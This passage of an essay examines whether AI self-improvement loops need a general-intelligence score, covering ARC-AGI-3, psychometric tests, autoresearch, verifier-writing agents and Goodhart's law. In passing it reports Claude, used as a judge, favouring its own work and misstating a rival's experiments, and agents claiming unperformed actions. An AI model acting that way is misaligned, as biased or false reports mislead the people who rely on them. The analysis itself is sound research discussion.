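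The weights are also less objective than they look, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Formally, it depends on the "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent A earns rewards of 0.8, 0.4 and 0 in them, and agent B earns 0.4, 0.4 and 1. A scores 0.25 and B scores 0.18. In a different language, the first environment might take 5 bits and the third only 2. B would then score higher than A, with 0.31 against 0.08.

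The usual defence is that complexities in two languages never differ by more than a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. But even a 20-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Hutter and Jan Leike later concluded in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the measure is "entirely subjective".

Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* mentions some computable substitutes, namely an approximation by Legg and Joel Veness and further measures by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe. Legg and Veness test an agent in a sample of randomly generated programs. This works for simple learning algorithms, but random programs have little in common with software projects or medical research, so their test wouldn't help a lab much in choosing between two language models.

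### Chollet's efficiency measure and ARC-AGI-3

Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence makes sense only relative to specific problems. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposes measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of by how skilled it already is. In The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he compares skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.

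If one program reaches a given standard at a new game after 100 practice games and another needs a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, provided neither started with built-in knowledge of the game. Chollet's formula roughly divides the difficulty of what a system learned by the prior knowledge and experience it used, then averages the result over a range of tasks. Somebody still has to choose the tasks and how much weight each one gets. The formula also relies on the lengths of shortest programs, so it is uncomputable, like Legg and Hutter's.

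In practice, Chollet and colleagues built a benchmark, ARC-AGI, whose first two versions consisted of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The 2024 and 2025 competitions didn't score efficiency because, as Hackett explains, it is too hard to compare the resources that very different systems use. Chollet relied instead on hidden puzzles meant to be new to both the program and its developer. If neither could have prepared for them, a high score should require efficient learning.

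But developers can guess what kinds of puzzles to expect. The winners in 2025 generated more and better practice puzzles and scored 24%. Hackett takes this as a sign that contestants could make progress without becoming more efficient. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competitions, came to suspect that leading models had also benefited from practice on similar puzzles. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data in training.

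ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games. The agent sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out both the rules and what counts as winning. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too alike.

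ARC-AGI-3 does score efficiency, by comparing the number of actions an agent takes on each level with the number people need when they first see it (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The best score by a leading model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 99.9% and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

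The model had also scored 62.7% with a different harness. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other harness, a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar gaps for newer models in December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
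|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The harness can affect a model's score more than the amount of reasoning does. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect for GPT-5.6 in July. Zeng and colleagues went further with a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program and test them against what happens in the game. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with this harness and a second attempt at the games where it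 did badly.

Neither harness gives the "true" score. Customers use a model together with its harness, so a lab should test the two together to measure how useful its product is, but keep the harness fixed to check whether its latest training run produced a better model. An improvement loop that could change both would need a way to distinguish improvements in the model from improvements in the harness, because the score alone doesn't separate them.

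The metric also doesn't account for computing. *ARC-AGI-3* uses a count of actions to cover data, time, computing and risk, but a model can think for as long as it likes between actions without losing marks. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) describes a system that had one GPU, nine hours and no internet access, and scored 16.5% on a hidden set of games. The paper lists systems without those limits that scored close to 100% on the public set. The games differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the unrestricted systems were efficient in actions partly because they used a lot of computing. Others have since narrowed the gap, and the winner of the 2026 offline competition scored 72.56%.

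ARC Prize spent $18,817 on Astra's 99.9% run. A lab could easily afford that a few times a year to choose a successor, but a training run that needed a million such evaluations would cost about $19 billion. A lab could train on single games for much less, but the games would then become familiar to the model.

The benchmark's main weakness now is that it leaves little room to measure further improvement. A system gets full marks by matching human efficiency on every level, so a successor that needed half as many actions as a person would also score 100%. Scores rose from under 1% to nearly full marks in less than six months. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and it plans a fourth version of the benchmark for early 2027 to test whether AI can invent new ideas.

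The results are still strong evidence that models can quickly learn rules they have never seen, which many sceptics had doubted. They are weaker evidence of how well models would do jobs away from a computer, because the games respond immediately and always have a definite way to win.

### Tests borrowed from human psychology

Psychologists have spent more than a century measuring mental abilities in people, and *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, applies their methods to AI. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The tests cover ten equally weighted areas from a standard theory of human abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision and speed. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

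This covers general capability better than any set of games, and the separate scores show a model's strengths and weaknesses. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories.

Equal weights are simple, but it is hard to justify counting hearing exactly as much as mathematics. Adding the scores also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. With a geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, strength elsewhere cannot make up for a zero, so GPT-5 would score zero overall because its memory score is zero. Zero might be more accurate than 57% for an office assistant that forgets everything overnight, but the missing memory might hardly matter for proving a theorem in one sitting.

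Validity is a bigger problem. Psychologists can infer something about a person's reasoning from a vocabulary test because vocabulary and reasoning tend to be correlated in people, but they need not be correlated in machines. Language models can recall more facts than any living person, yet some still fail at reasoning that a child can do. The evidence that these tests predict performance elsewhere comes mostly from humans, so researchers would have to collect new evidence for AI.

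The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. It could help a lab find out what its model still lacks, but it couldn't rank two successors that were both above that level in all ten areas.

### Indices that combine many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index takes a statistical approach to headroom. It uses item response theory, which exam boards use to compare pupils who have sat different papers. The model's expected score on a benchmark is

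1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch fits all these numbers at once, using the scores that many models have obtained on many benchmarks.

If two benchmarks have *a* = 1 and difficulties of 0 and 3, a model with a capability of 0 should get 50% on the easy one and 5% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 3 should get 95% and 50%, and one with a capability of 5 should get 99% and 88%. The hard benchmark separates the last two models much better than the easy one does. If the middle model has been run on both benchmarks, its scores link them, so Epoch can compare the weakest and strongest models even if those two were never run on the same benchmark. When the best models get close to the maximum score on a benchmark, as they have on FrontierMath, Epoch can add a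 harder one without starting a new scale.

The index is also easy to compute when the benchmark results already exist. Its weights come from the data, which makes them less arbitrary than ten equal weights. But they reflect how well each benchmark separates existing models, not how much anyone cares about the ability it tests. If most of the benchmarks test coding and mathematics, *C* will mostly measure coding and mathematics.

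A single number can summarise benchmark scores this well because they rise and fall together. Statisticians describe the pattern with a factor model, in which a model's score on each benchmark is

score = *b* + *λg* + *e*

Here *g* is the model's level on a general factor shared by all benchmarks, *λ* is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor, *b* is a constant for the benchmark, and *e* is the remainder. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto, 2024) found that one such factor accounted for about 80% of the variation in benchmark scores across language models. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI later found a second factor and called it "Claudiness", because Anthropic's Claude models were, for their overall level, strong on agent tasks and weaker on vision and mathematics.

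The correlation between scores doesn't show that raising one will raise the rest. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words, but teaching a child new words doesn't make the child taller. Language models differ in how much computing and data went into them, and both affect nearly every score, much as age affects both height and vocabulary.

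Suppose a small, a medium and a large model score 40, 60 and 80 on coding and 45, 65 and 85 on writing, so the two scores are perfectly correlated. A lab then trains the medium model on coding alone until it also scores 80. Based on the correlation, we would expect its writing score to be 85, but it could still be 65 or have fallen to 62. We can't tell from the original data, because none of the three models had extra training on coding alone. An average of the two scores would rise whether or not writing improved.

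An index that works well for models that labs trained in the usual way can be a poor guide to the general capability of a model that a self-improvement loop has trained mainly on one skill. The only way to find out whether coding practice improves writing is to train a model on coding and then test its writing.

### Rewarding an agent for designing better learners

If a lab could measure how well agents learn, it might be able to train AI to design learning agents. Alexander, replying to *Reward is enough* by Silver and colleagues, asks whether any environment could reward designing them. He reasons that because some people can design learning agents, reward must be enough for that ability if it is enough for general intelligence.

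The paper describes an environment that might do it:

1. The environment picks a random number *k*.
2. The agent has *k* keystrokes in which to write a new agent, its "child", and a proof that the child will always respond instead of getting stuck.
3. A measure *f* gives the child a score.
4. The parent receives that score as its reward, and the process starts again.

The fixed number of keystrokes stops the parent from producing many simple children. Without it, a child worth 1 point that took 10 keystrokes would score 0.1 points per keystroke, and a better child worth 2 points that took 100 keystrokes would score only 0.02.

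The approach depends on *f*, a measure of general intelligence, and Alexander complains that Silver and colleagues never supply one. Legg and Hutter's measure can't be used because no program can compute it. Alexander would like to see someone try approximations of it but doubts that the results would be dramatic.

One reply is that *f* doesn't have to be general. In Greenblatt's small research tasks, which are close to Alexander's environment, *f* is the performance of the model that the agent trains. So an environment can reward designing better learners, as long as "better" means better at something the lab can measure.

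*Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* (Chojecki, 2025) studies loops that generate outputs, score them with a verifier, and use the scores to update the agent. It proves that an agent can't expect to improve this way unless the verifier distinguishes good outputs from bad ones. This is because the update makes each output more likely in proportion to its score, but the probabilities still have to add up to one. If every output gets the same score, the changes cancel out on average.

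This supports sceptics who say that self-improvement needs a signal, but not the stronger claim that the signal has to measure general capability. One of Chojecki's main examples is AlphaGo Zero, whose verifier was the rules of Go. The paper does define an overall capability score, but somebody has to choose the tasks it covers and how often each comes up beforehand. The loop needs a verifier whose scores tend to push the agent towards a higher overall score. A verifier for coding could do that if coding practice also helped with the other tasks.

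Recursion adds a difficulty, because the child also has to be a good designer. Alexander points out that an agent with a high average across many environments may still do badly at design. To test the child's design ability directly, the lab would have to let it design a grandchild and then score the grandchild. If training each generation takes a month, each measurement takes at least two months, and checking one more generation takes three. But this test is narrower than a test of general capability. Even if the descendants couldn't write novels, a lab that only wanted the loop to continue would just need them to be good at AI research.

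Alexander also considers the objection that reinforcement learning could help people build general AI without designing better agents itself. Alexander replies that by this standard one might as well say "a word processor is enough". That is a fair point about what Silver and colleagues claimed, but a lab has no reason to mind if its researchers do part of the work.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

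All these measures produce a single number, but some critics think intelligence isn't a single quantity. In *Fighting human hubris*, Hoffmann (2023) uses octopuses and machine learning systems to argue against a human-centred idea of intelligence. An octopus can get out of a closed jar but couldn't herd sheep, and it isn't obvious what it would mean to rank it above or below a sheepdog.

A number can still be useful without corresponding to one thing in the world. National income combines bread and haircuts by using their prices as weights. A lab could do the same with capability by weighting each task by what people pay for it. These weights are probably the easiest for a company that sells AI to defend, but if AI makes coding nearly free, coding loses most of its weight. A model could then get better at everything and score lower than its predecessor. Fixing the prices at one date avoids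 this, but the weights then go out of date.

Hackett has a different objection, that general intelligence isn't a collection of solved problems. On this view, people are general because they interpret each new problem in light of lasting goals, such as finding food or information, while a language model does nothing until someone prompts it. ARC-AGI-3 partly addresses this, because models now work out a game's goal without being told. But the designers still set a winning condition for every game, and discovering someone else's goal is easier than deciding what is worth doing.

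The objection also counts against the claim that self-improvement *needs* a score for general intelligence. If no such quantity exists, evolution can't have selected for it, yet people still became capable of many things. But a lab would still struggle to rank its models once they had different strengths.

Instead of using a single score, the lab might adopt a new model whenever it beats the current one on most tests. Suppose model A scores 60, 40 and 50 on coding, writing and planning. Model C scores 40, 50 and 60, which beats A on writing and planning, so the lab switches to C. Model B then scores 50, 60 and 40, which beats C on coding and writing, so the lab switches again. But A beats B on coding and planning, so a third switch returns the lab to A. Any fixed set of weights would prevent this, because a score that rises at every step can't return to its starting point. This is a good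 reason for a lab to choose some weights even if it can't show that they are the right ones.

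## The signals that improvement loops run on today

Companies and hobbyists already run improvement loops without a measure of general capability. They use narrower signals, which differ considerably in what they can score and how trustworthy they are.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published the results of autoresearch, a project that puts a coding agent in charge of improving the training code for a small language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes and checks its prediction loss on text that the model hasn't seen. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

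Every run gets 300 seconds on a single H100 chip, according to *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), which uses the same task. The fixed time makes very different changes comparable. A larger model learns more from each piece of text but gets through less text in five minutes, and the loss shows which effect is bigger. In *AutoScientists* (2026), where a team of agents worked on the task, one change cut the model's parameters by 8% and allowed 14.4% more training steps. That helped in a five-minute run, but it might hurt in a run that lasts months.

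Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, as Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. About 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, but this hardly matters because each one takes five minutes and runs unsupervised. The 20 changes shortened the training of a larger model by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). Some of them corrected oversights, such as a missing scaling factor in the model's attention mechanism. Later changes from autoresearch helped reduce the time to 1.65 hours, according to the software company Apidog.

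The agents make several kinds of change. *Beneath the Diff* (2026), which studies how such loops narrow to a few kinds, gives examples from the more varied early stage of one run. The agent altered an optimiser setting in iteration 14, replaced the model's normalisation layers in iteration 27, and switched to longer passages of text in iteration 39.

Kahn points out that the agent was tuning a different, much smaller model, so it wasn't improving itself. The training code was only 630 lines long. Karpathy expects every leading lab to run larger versions of this setup, in which swarms of agents tune small models and pass the best ideas up to bigger ones. Like the sceptics, he calls this "just engineering", but he means that it will work.

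Karpathy, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), timed how long the larger model took to match GPT-2 on CORE, a score that combines 22 evaluations, rather than how long it took to reach a given loss. The agent had chosen its changes by the loss of a small model, and those changes helped the larger model reach this fairly broad test score sooner. This is some evidence that loss can stand in for wider ability, though only up to the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

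### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, the older contest that Patel suggested as a practice task for agents, also uses prediction loss. Over nearly 100 records, the time needed to reach the target loss on eight H100 chips fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 39.9 seconds by October 2026. Some of the ideas have spread beyond the contest. Muon, an optimiser (the part of the training code that uses errors to adjust the weights), first appeared in the speedrun and was later used to train the large Chinese model Kimi K2.

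One track of the nanoGPT speedrun contest fixes the model and the data, so competitors can change only the optimiser and a few related settings. They try to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two agents that worked on this track for two weeks. After about 10,000 runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had set a record of 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990.

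The agents were very good at trying out settings and combining published methods. When Prime Intellect then required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline. Both conditions used the same score, which was an excellent signal, so a missing signal can't explain the difference. The agents lacked good ideas, and they also made mistakes of judgment that the score didn't prevent, such as abandoning a new optimiser after testing it without first adjusting the learning rate.

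Those models were from May 2026. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* is a larger comparison with newer models, made after the human record had fallen to 2,600 steps. Claude Fable 5 cut the count from 3,290 steps to 2,726 in 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record. It had closed only 41% after the first day, so the signal was still producing gains a week later.

In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the main-track record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Brunborg used the computer's CPUs, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a table of which tokens follow each short sequence of tokens in 37 billion tokens of text. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

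The test text includes familiar passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice*. Hints reduce the model's loss on these passages from 3.4–4.6 to 0.03–0.19, which means it typically gives the right token a probability of 83–97% instead of 1–3%. Most of the overall gain, though, came from more ordinary text, such as birthday wishes and advertisements.

A lab might well want a model that looks things up, but a table of past text is much less useful for a problem that nobody has written about. Better lookup and better handling of new problems both lower the loss, so an improvement loop can't distinguish them using the loss alone.

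### Prediction loss as a general signal

Prediction loss might still be the general signal that sceptics say nobody has. The standard form is the cross-entropy,

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), summed over all *N* tokens

where *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model gave to token *i* after reading everything before it. Autoresearch converts the total into bits per byte, dividing it by log 2 times the number of bytes in the text. This allows a fair comparison between models that split text into different tokens. The starting code in *AutoScientists* scored 0.995, and since a byte is eight bits, a model like that could compress the text to about an eighth of its size.

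The case for loss as a general signal is strong. Training models to reduce it has already produced broad abilities, and it measures improvements far too small to show up on a pass-or-fail test. It also covers every subject in the text. Knowing some mathematics helps a model predict the last line of a proof, and knowing some law helps it predict how a court judgment ends.

Loss is much weaker as a score for choosing between successors, because it counts every token equally. Suppose a model has an average loss of 2.000, and 1% of the tokens are the difficult steps in chains of reasoning. If an improvement raises the probability the model gives each of these steps from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss on those tokens falls from 0.69 to 0.11. The model's chance of getting ten such steps right in a row rises from 0.1% to 35%, which could make a useless assistant useful. The average loss, however, falls only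 from 2.000 to 1.994.

A lab could detect a fall of 0.006 in the average loss, given enough text and repeated runs, but the fall might not come from better reasoning. Making all the other tokens 0.6% more probable would lower the average by the same amount and leave the model's reasoning as bad as before. The lab can measure the loss on difficult reasoning separately, but then somebody has to decide which text counts as difficult and how much weight to give it. Somebody has to make the same choice about the rest of the test text. Advertisements, for example, count for a lot if the lab tests on web pages and for nothing if it tests on its own code.

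Loss also rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it is true. If a web page says that 17 × 24 = 418, a model that is certain of the correct answer, 408, gets a worse score than one that expects people to make mistakes. This doesn't matter much until the model knows more than the people who wrote the text.

Finally, the loss doesn't score what an agent does. A model might predict each command in a log of an engineer's work very well, but the log contains only the situations that the engineer got into. If the model is used as an agent and deletes the wrong file on its third command, it is in a situation that the log doesn't cover, and its loss on the log is weak evidence of whether it can recover. Measuring that requires letting the agent act and checking the result.

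### Proof checkers and program scores

Karpathy claims that a swarm of agents can optimise any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. If so, the important question is which metrics people can trust. Chen and colleagues rank the signals in a "verification hierarchy", with formal verifiers at the top and a model's assessment of itself at the bottom. They observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use signals near the top. This is a pattern in the literature, not an experimental result, and it may partly reflect the fact that subjects with good checkers also attract more researchers.

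Formal proof checkers provide the most reliable signal in use. They accept a proof only if every step follows from the rules, so a model can safely learn even from proofs that the people training it can't understand.

A proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the statement as written. If an engineer's only requirement for a sorting program is "the output is in ascending order", a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The engineer also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A proof checker also doesn't score how interesting a theorem is or how close a failed proof is to being correct.

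Scores for programs measure more of what labs want. AlphaEvolve runs each candidate kernel and times it, and the time is almost exactly what Google cares about, provided the kernel still gives the right output. Timing also shows partial progress, so the search can build on a 2% gain. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) notes that AlphaEvolve has found scheduling rules that now run in Google's production systems. AlphaEvolve also made one of Gemini's training kernels 23% faster, but this reduced total training time by only about 1% because the kernel accounted for a small part of the work. The kernel's score was accurate, but people had to decide that this kernel was worth speeding up.

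Test suites are a less reliable program score than running time, because a suite checks only the cases that its author thought of. Even careful authors miss a lot. Zhang and colleagues describe how 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid fix, and the project discarded 68.3% of the tasks. It picked 500 of the rest for a verified version, and a year later 26 of those still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

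### Environments that labs buy

Most jobs can't be scored with a proof checker or a stopwatch, so labs pay companies such as Mechanize and Trajectory Labs to build reinforcement learning environments. An environment for an airline agent might consist of a database of bookings, a simulated customer who wants a refund, and a scoring program that compares the database before and after the conversation.

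The comparison shows whether the refund went through, but a good agent must also do things the customer never mentions. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, it has to get confirmation before issuing the refund and report back afterwards. The airline's policy requires these steps, so whoever builds the environment has to know the policy and write a check for each one. Labs that buy environments are paying in large part for that knowledge.

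Quality control adds to the cost. If environment builders discarded tasks at the same rate as the SWE-bench screeners, they would need to draft about 31,500 tasks to keep 10,000. AI can make each draft cheaper by writing many of them, but people or software still have to find the bad ones.

An environment gives a lab a training signal for a skill that had none, but it scores that skill only in the version of the job its builders imagined. If the simulated customer always answers politely and knows the booking number, the score doesn't measure whether the agent can deal with a rude customer who doesn't know it.

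### Judging models and a model's own confidence

An essay or a piece of advice may have no final state to check, but a lab can ask another model to grade it, often using a list of criteria. Judging models can score nearly anything that fits into text, so they cover far more tasks than programs do. However, their errors and biases affect the scores.

Prime Intellect saw one such bias when Claude helped to analyse the contest between the two agents. Claude tended to overrate its own work and underrate that of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It once reported that Codex had never repeated its experiments with different random seeds, then corrected itself when staff objected. The company describes these observations as mostly impressions. If they are accurate, a loop that relied on Claude's judgement to choose between the two agents would have been biased towards Claude.

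A judge that reads only the conversation can also mistake an agent's claim for an action. If the agent writes "the booking is cancelled" without cancelling it, the judge may accept the claim, whereas a program that checks the database would find the booking still active. Zhang and colleagues describe an automatically written verifier that accepted a run because the customer had mentioned a date of birth, although the database contained no record of an identity check.

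The weakest signal is the model's own assessment of its answer, though it does contain some information. If a model picks the right one of two answers 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the majority answer from 25 attempts will be right about 85% of the time. Training the model to give that answer would then make it more accurate. But on a question where it picks the wrong answer 60% of the time, the same training would make it less accurate, and the model's confidence doesn't show which case applies.

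Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its work has similar limits. Chen and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' finding that language models largely can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. They also describe a study of literary translation across nine models and seven language pairs. Rewriting improved a translation's fluency, style and terminology, but had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well it conveyed the original meaning.

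*The Mirror Loop* (2025) found that when models repeatedly revised their own answers without outside feedback, the amount of change between versions fell by 55%. This suggests the models ran out of new things to say, but a model that had found the right answer should also stop changing it. Huang's result is stronger evidence because it concerns whether the answers were correct, which the amount of change doesn't show.

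Chen and colleagues report that almost every new system for revising answers relies on an outside check, such as running the code, searching for a source or calling a solver. They say this has made the systems less autonomous but more reliable. Self-criticism works better when the model is checking an explicit constraint, such as a word limit, than when it is reconsidering an open-ended argument.

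### Whether checking matters more than capability

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, argue that improvement loops exist where checking is easy, more than where models are good. They counted 55 loops across 22 domains and placed each domain on one of five rungs, according to how its main practical benchmark decides success:

1. executable tests or exact answers;
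2. simulation;
3. reproducing a published result;
4. carrying out a procedure with a physical instrument;
5. an expert's criteria, with no ground truth.

Of the 55 loops, 53 are on the first three rungs. One loop in robotic manipulation is on rung 4, and one in law, for the narrow task of classifying criminal charges, is on rung 5. The number of loops more than doubled in August 2026, but none of the 33 new ones was above rung 2, and eight domains still had no loop.

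Domains where checking is harder have fewer improvement loops (correlation −0.75), and domains where models are more capable have more (0.64). These correlations overlap because models tend to be better at things that are easy to check. When Tan and colleagues hold the difficulty of checking constant, the correlation with capability drops to 0.45 and is no longer statistically significant. The correlation with difficulty is still −0.67 when they hold capability constant.

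Individual domains also fit the argument. Models score between 68 and 81 on exam-style questions in economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy, about as well as in many domains with plenty of loops. But these five domains have only one loop among them, the charge classifier. Robotic manipulation has a loop even though models score only 12.8 there.

These data can't show that checking matters more than capability. Only 17 of the 22 domains have a capability score, and with so few, the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap heavily. The interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.77 for the capability correlation and from about 0.26 to 0.87 for the rung correlation, ignoring its sign.

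The measure of capability is also poor. Exam questions test what a model can recall. Tan and colleagues compared six pairs of benchmarks and found that scores for practical work were 35 to 83 points lower than exam scores, though these gaps are rough because five of the six pairs compare different systems. Measuring something badly usually weakens its correlations, so capability might have explained more of the pattern if the study had measured how well models do the work of a historian or an economist.

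The study's biggest weakness is that it counts only the loops researchers have built. A graduate student with a deadline will choose a task that can be scored automatically. The lack of loops in philosophy might mean that they fail there, or that hardly anyone has tried. So the study is good evidence that researchers build improvement loops where checking is easy, but only weak evidence that loops can't work without easy checking.

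The paper's system, MetaRSI-v1, doesn't settle the question either. It changes a model's training data, harness and weights in turn. The model being improved plays every role in the loop except evaluator, and the system can't alter the evaluator. Tan and colleagues want self-improvement to reach subjects where argument and measurement determine what is correct, but they tested the system on code and on science questions with fixed answers, which a program can check.

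### Agents that write verifiers

If improvement loops tend to be run where results can be checked well, then AI that writes verifiers could extend them to many more tasks. *Veritas*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at ByteDance and two American universities, tests how well agents can write them. An agent receives a task's description and starting files, and writes a program to check other agents' later attempts, without seeing a correct solution or any of those attempts.

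Veritas, the harness the paper is named after, helps the agent in three ways. It lists the evidence the verifier will have, so that the agent doesn't write a check for something the verifier can't see. If the verifier will be able to read what the other agent said and did, Veritas also offers a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline operations. Finally, it gives the agent nine short principles, one of which is that each check should be as loose as possible while still telling right from wrong.

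Zhang and colleagues compared the new verifiers' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' official verifiers, after removing official verdicts that failed their checks. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts that agree and *p*ₑ is the share that would agree by chance. Suppose half of the attempts are correct, a verifier passes half of them, and its verdict is right on 86 out of 100. Chance alone would give 50, so *κ* = 0.36/0.5 = 0.72. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. The scores below treat a missing verdict as a wrong one, and every harness used the same model, GLM-5.2.

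| Benchmark | Kind of task | Veritas | Best of seven other harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | Serving airline and bank customers | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| TB-Science | Scientific computing | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench | Varied work on a command line | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The verifiers mostly err by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, they accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, which are correct by definition. A verifier that rejects the reference solution will probably reject most other good solutions to the same task, so a model training on that task would learn little or nothing. This wastes compute, but it is a safer mistake than accepting wrong answers, which the official verifiers do more often.

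More information made the problem worse unless the agent also had principles for using it. With all three kinds of help, the score on τ²-bench was 0.79. Without the nine principles, it fell to 0.25, below the 0.56 that the same harness scored with no help, because the agent wrote extra checks that rejected correct work. Veritas's advantage may also depend on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's own harness produced better verifiers than Veritas on all three execution-based benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues could compare.

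Zhang and colleagues used an improvement loop to refine Veritas. A model or a researcher proposed a change, and the loop kept it only if agreement with the official verdicts rose on a separate set of tasks. Four of 32 rounds produced a change that passed this test. The loop improved a tool for making signals, but it relied on an existing signal, the official verdicts. Nobody has yet shown that training a model with these verifiers improves it, and the researchers plan to test this next.

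If the verifiers get much better, a lab could have agents write them for a million tasks from every kind of work that leaves a digital record. The lab wouldn't need to combine the scores for training, because each attempt needs only the score for its own task. The mix of tasks would determine which skills got the most practice. The collection could therefore provide a broad training signal without producing a single score for general capability.

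Using the collection to choose between two successors would be harder, because the verifiers' mistakes would make some skills count more than others. Suppose the verifiers for coding accept 95% of correct answers and those for legal work accept 45%, and neither accepts a wrong one. A model that improves by ten percentage points at coding would gain 9.5 points on the coding tests, while one that improves as much at legal work would gain only 4.5 on the legal tests. Even if the lab values the two skills equally, the coding improvement would add about twice as much to the total score, so a loop that selects models by that total would favour coding.

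The lab could correct for this if it knew how often each verifier was wrong. *Veritas* measures these error rates by comparing new verifiers with official ones, which works for bug fixes and airline refunds because people have already built trusted checks for them. For history, economics or clinical judgment, the lab would first need answers graded by experts, and the experts would have to agree often enough for their grades to be useful.

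## What happens when an imperfect score is optimised

Every verifier makes some mistakes, and an improvement loop keeps whatever scores highest. A proposal can score highest because it is good or because the verifier overrated it. The more proposals a loop tries, the more chances it has to find one that the verifier overrates.

This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known wording, about a measure that becomes a target, to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Reed applies the law to whole labs in forecasting that their scores will rise while real ability lags. The damage depends a great deal on what kind of errors a score has, although people often quote the law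 as if every measure must fail.

### Lucky scores

Suppose a loop produces 1,000 proposals whose true gains follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It measures each proposal once, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2. Variances add, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 4 = 5 and a standard deviation of about 2.24. A formula from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard bell curve as roughly

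(0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴

For 1,000 draws this is 3.24, so the best proposal should score about 3.24 × 2.24, or 7.2.

Most of that score is luck. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results*, works out how much of a noisy result to believe:

expected true gain = score × (variance of true gains) / (variance of true gains + variance of errors)

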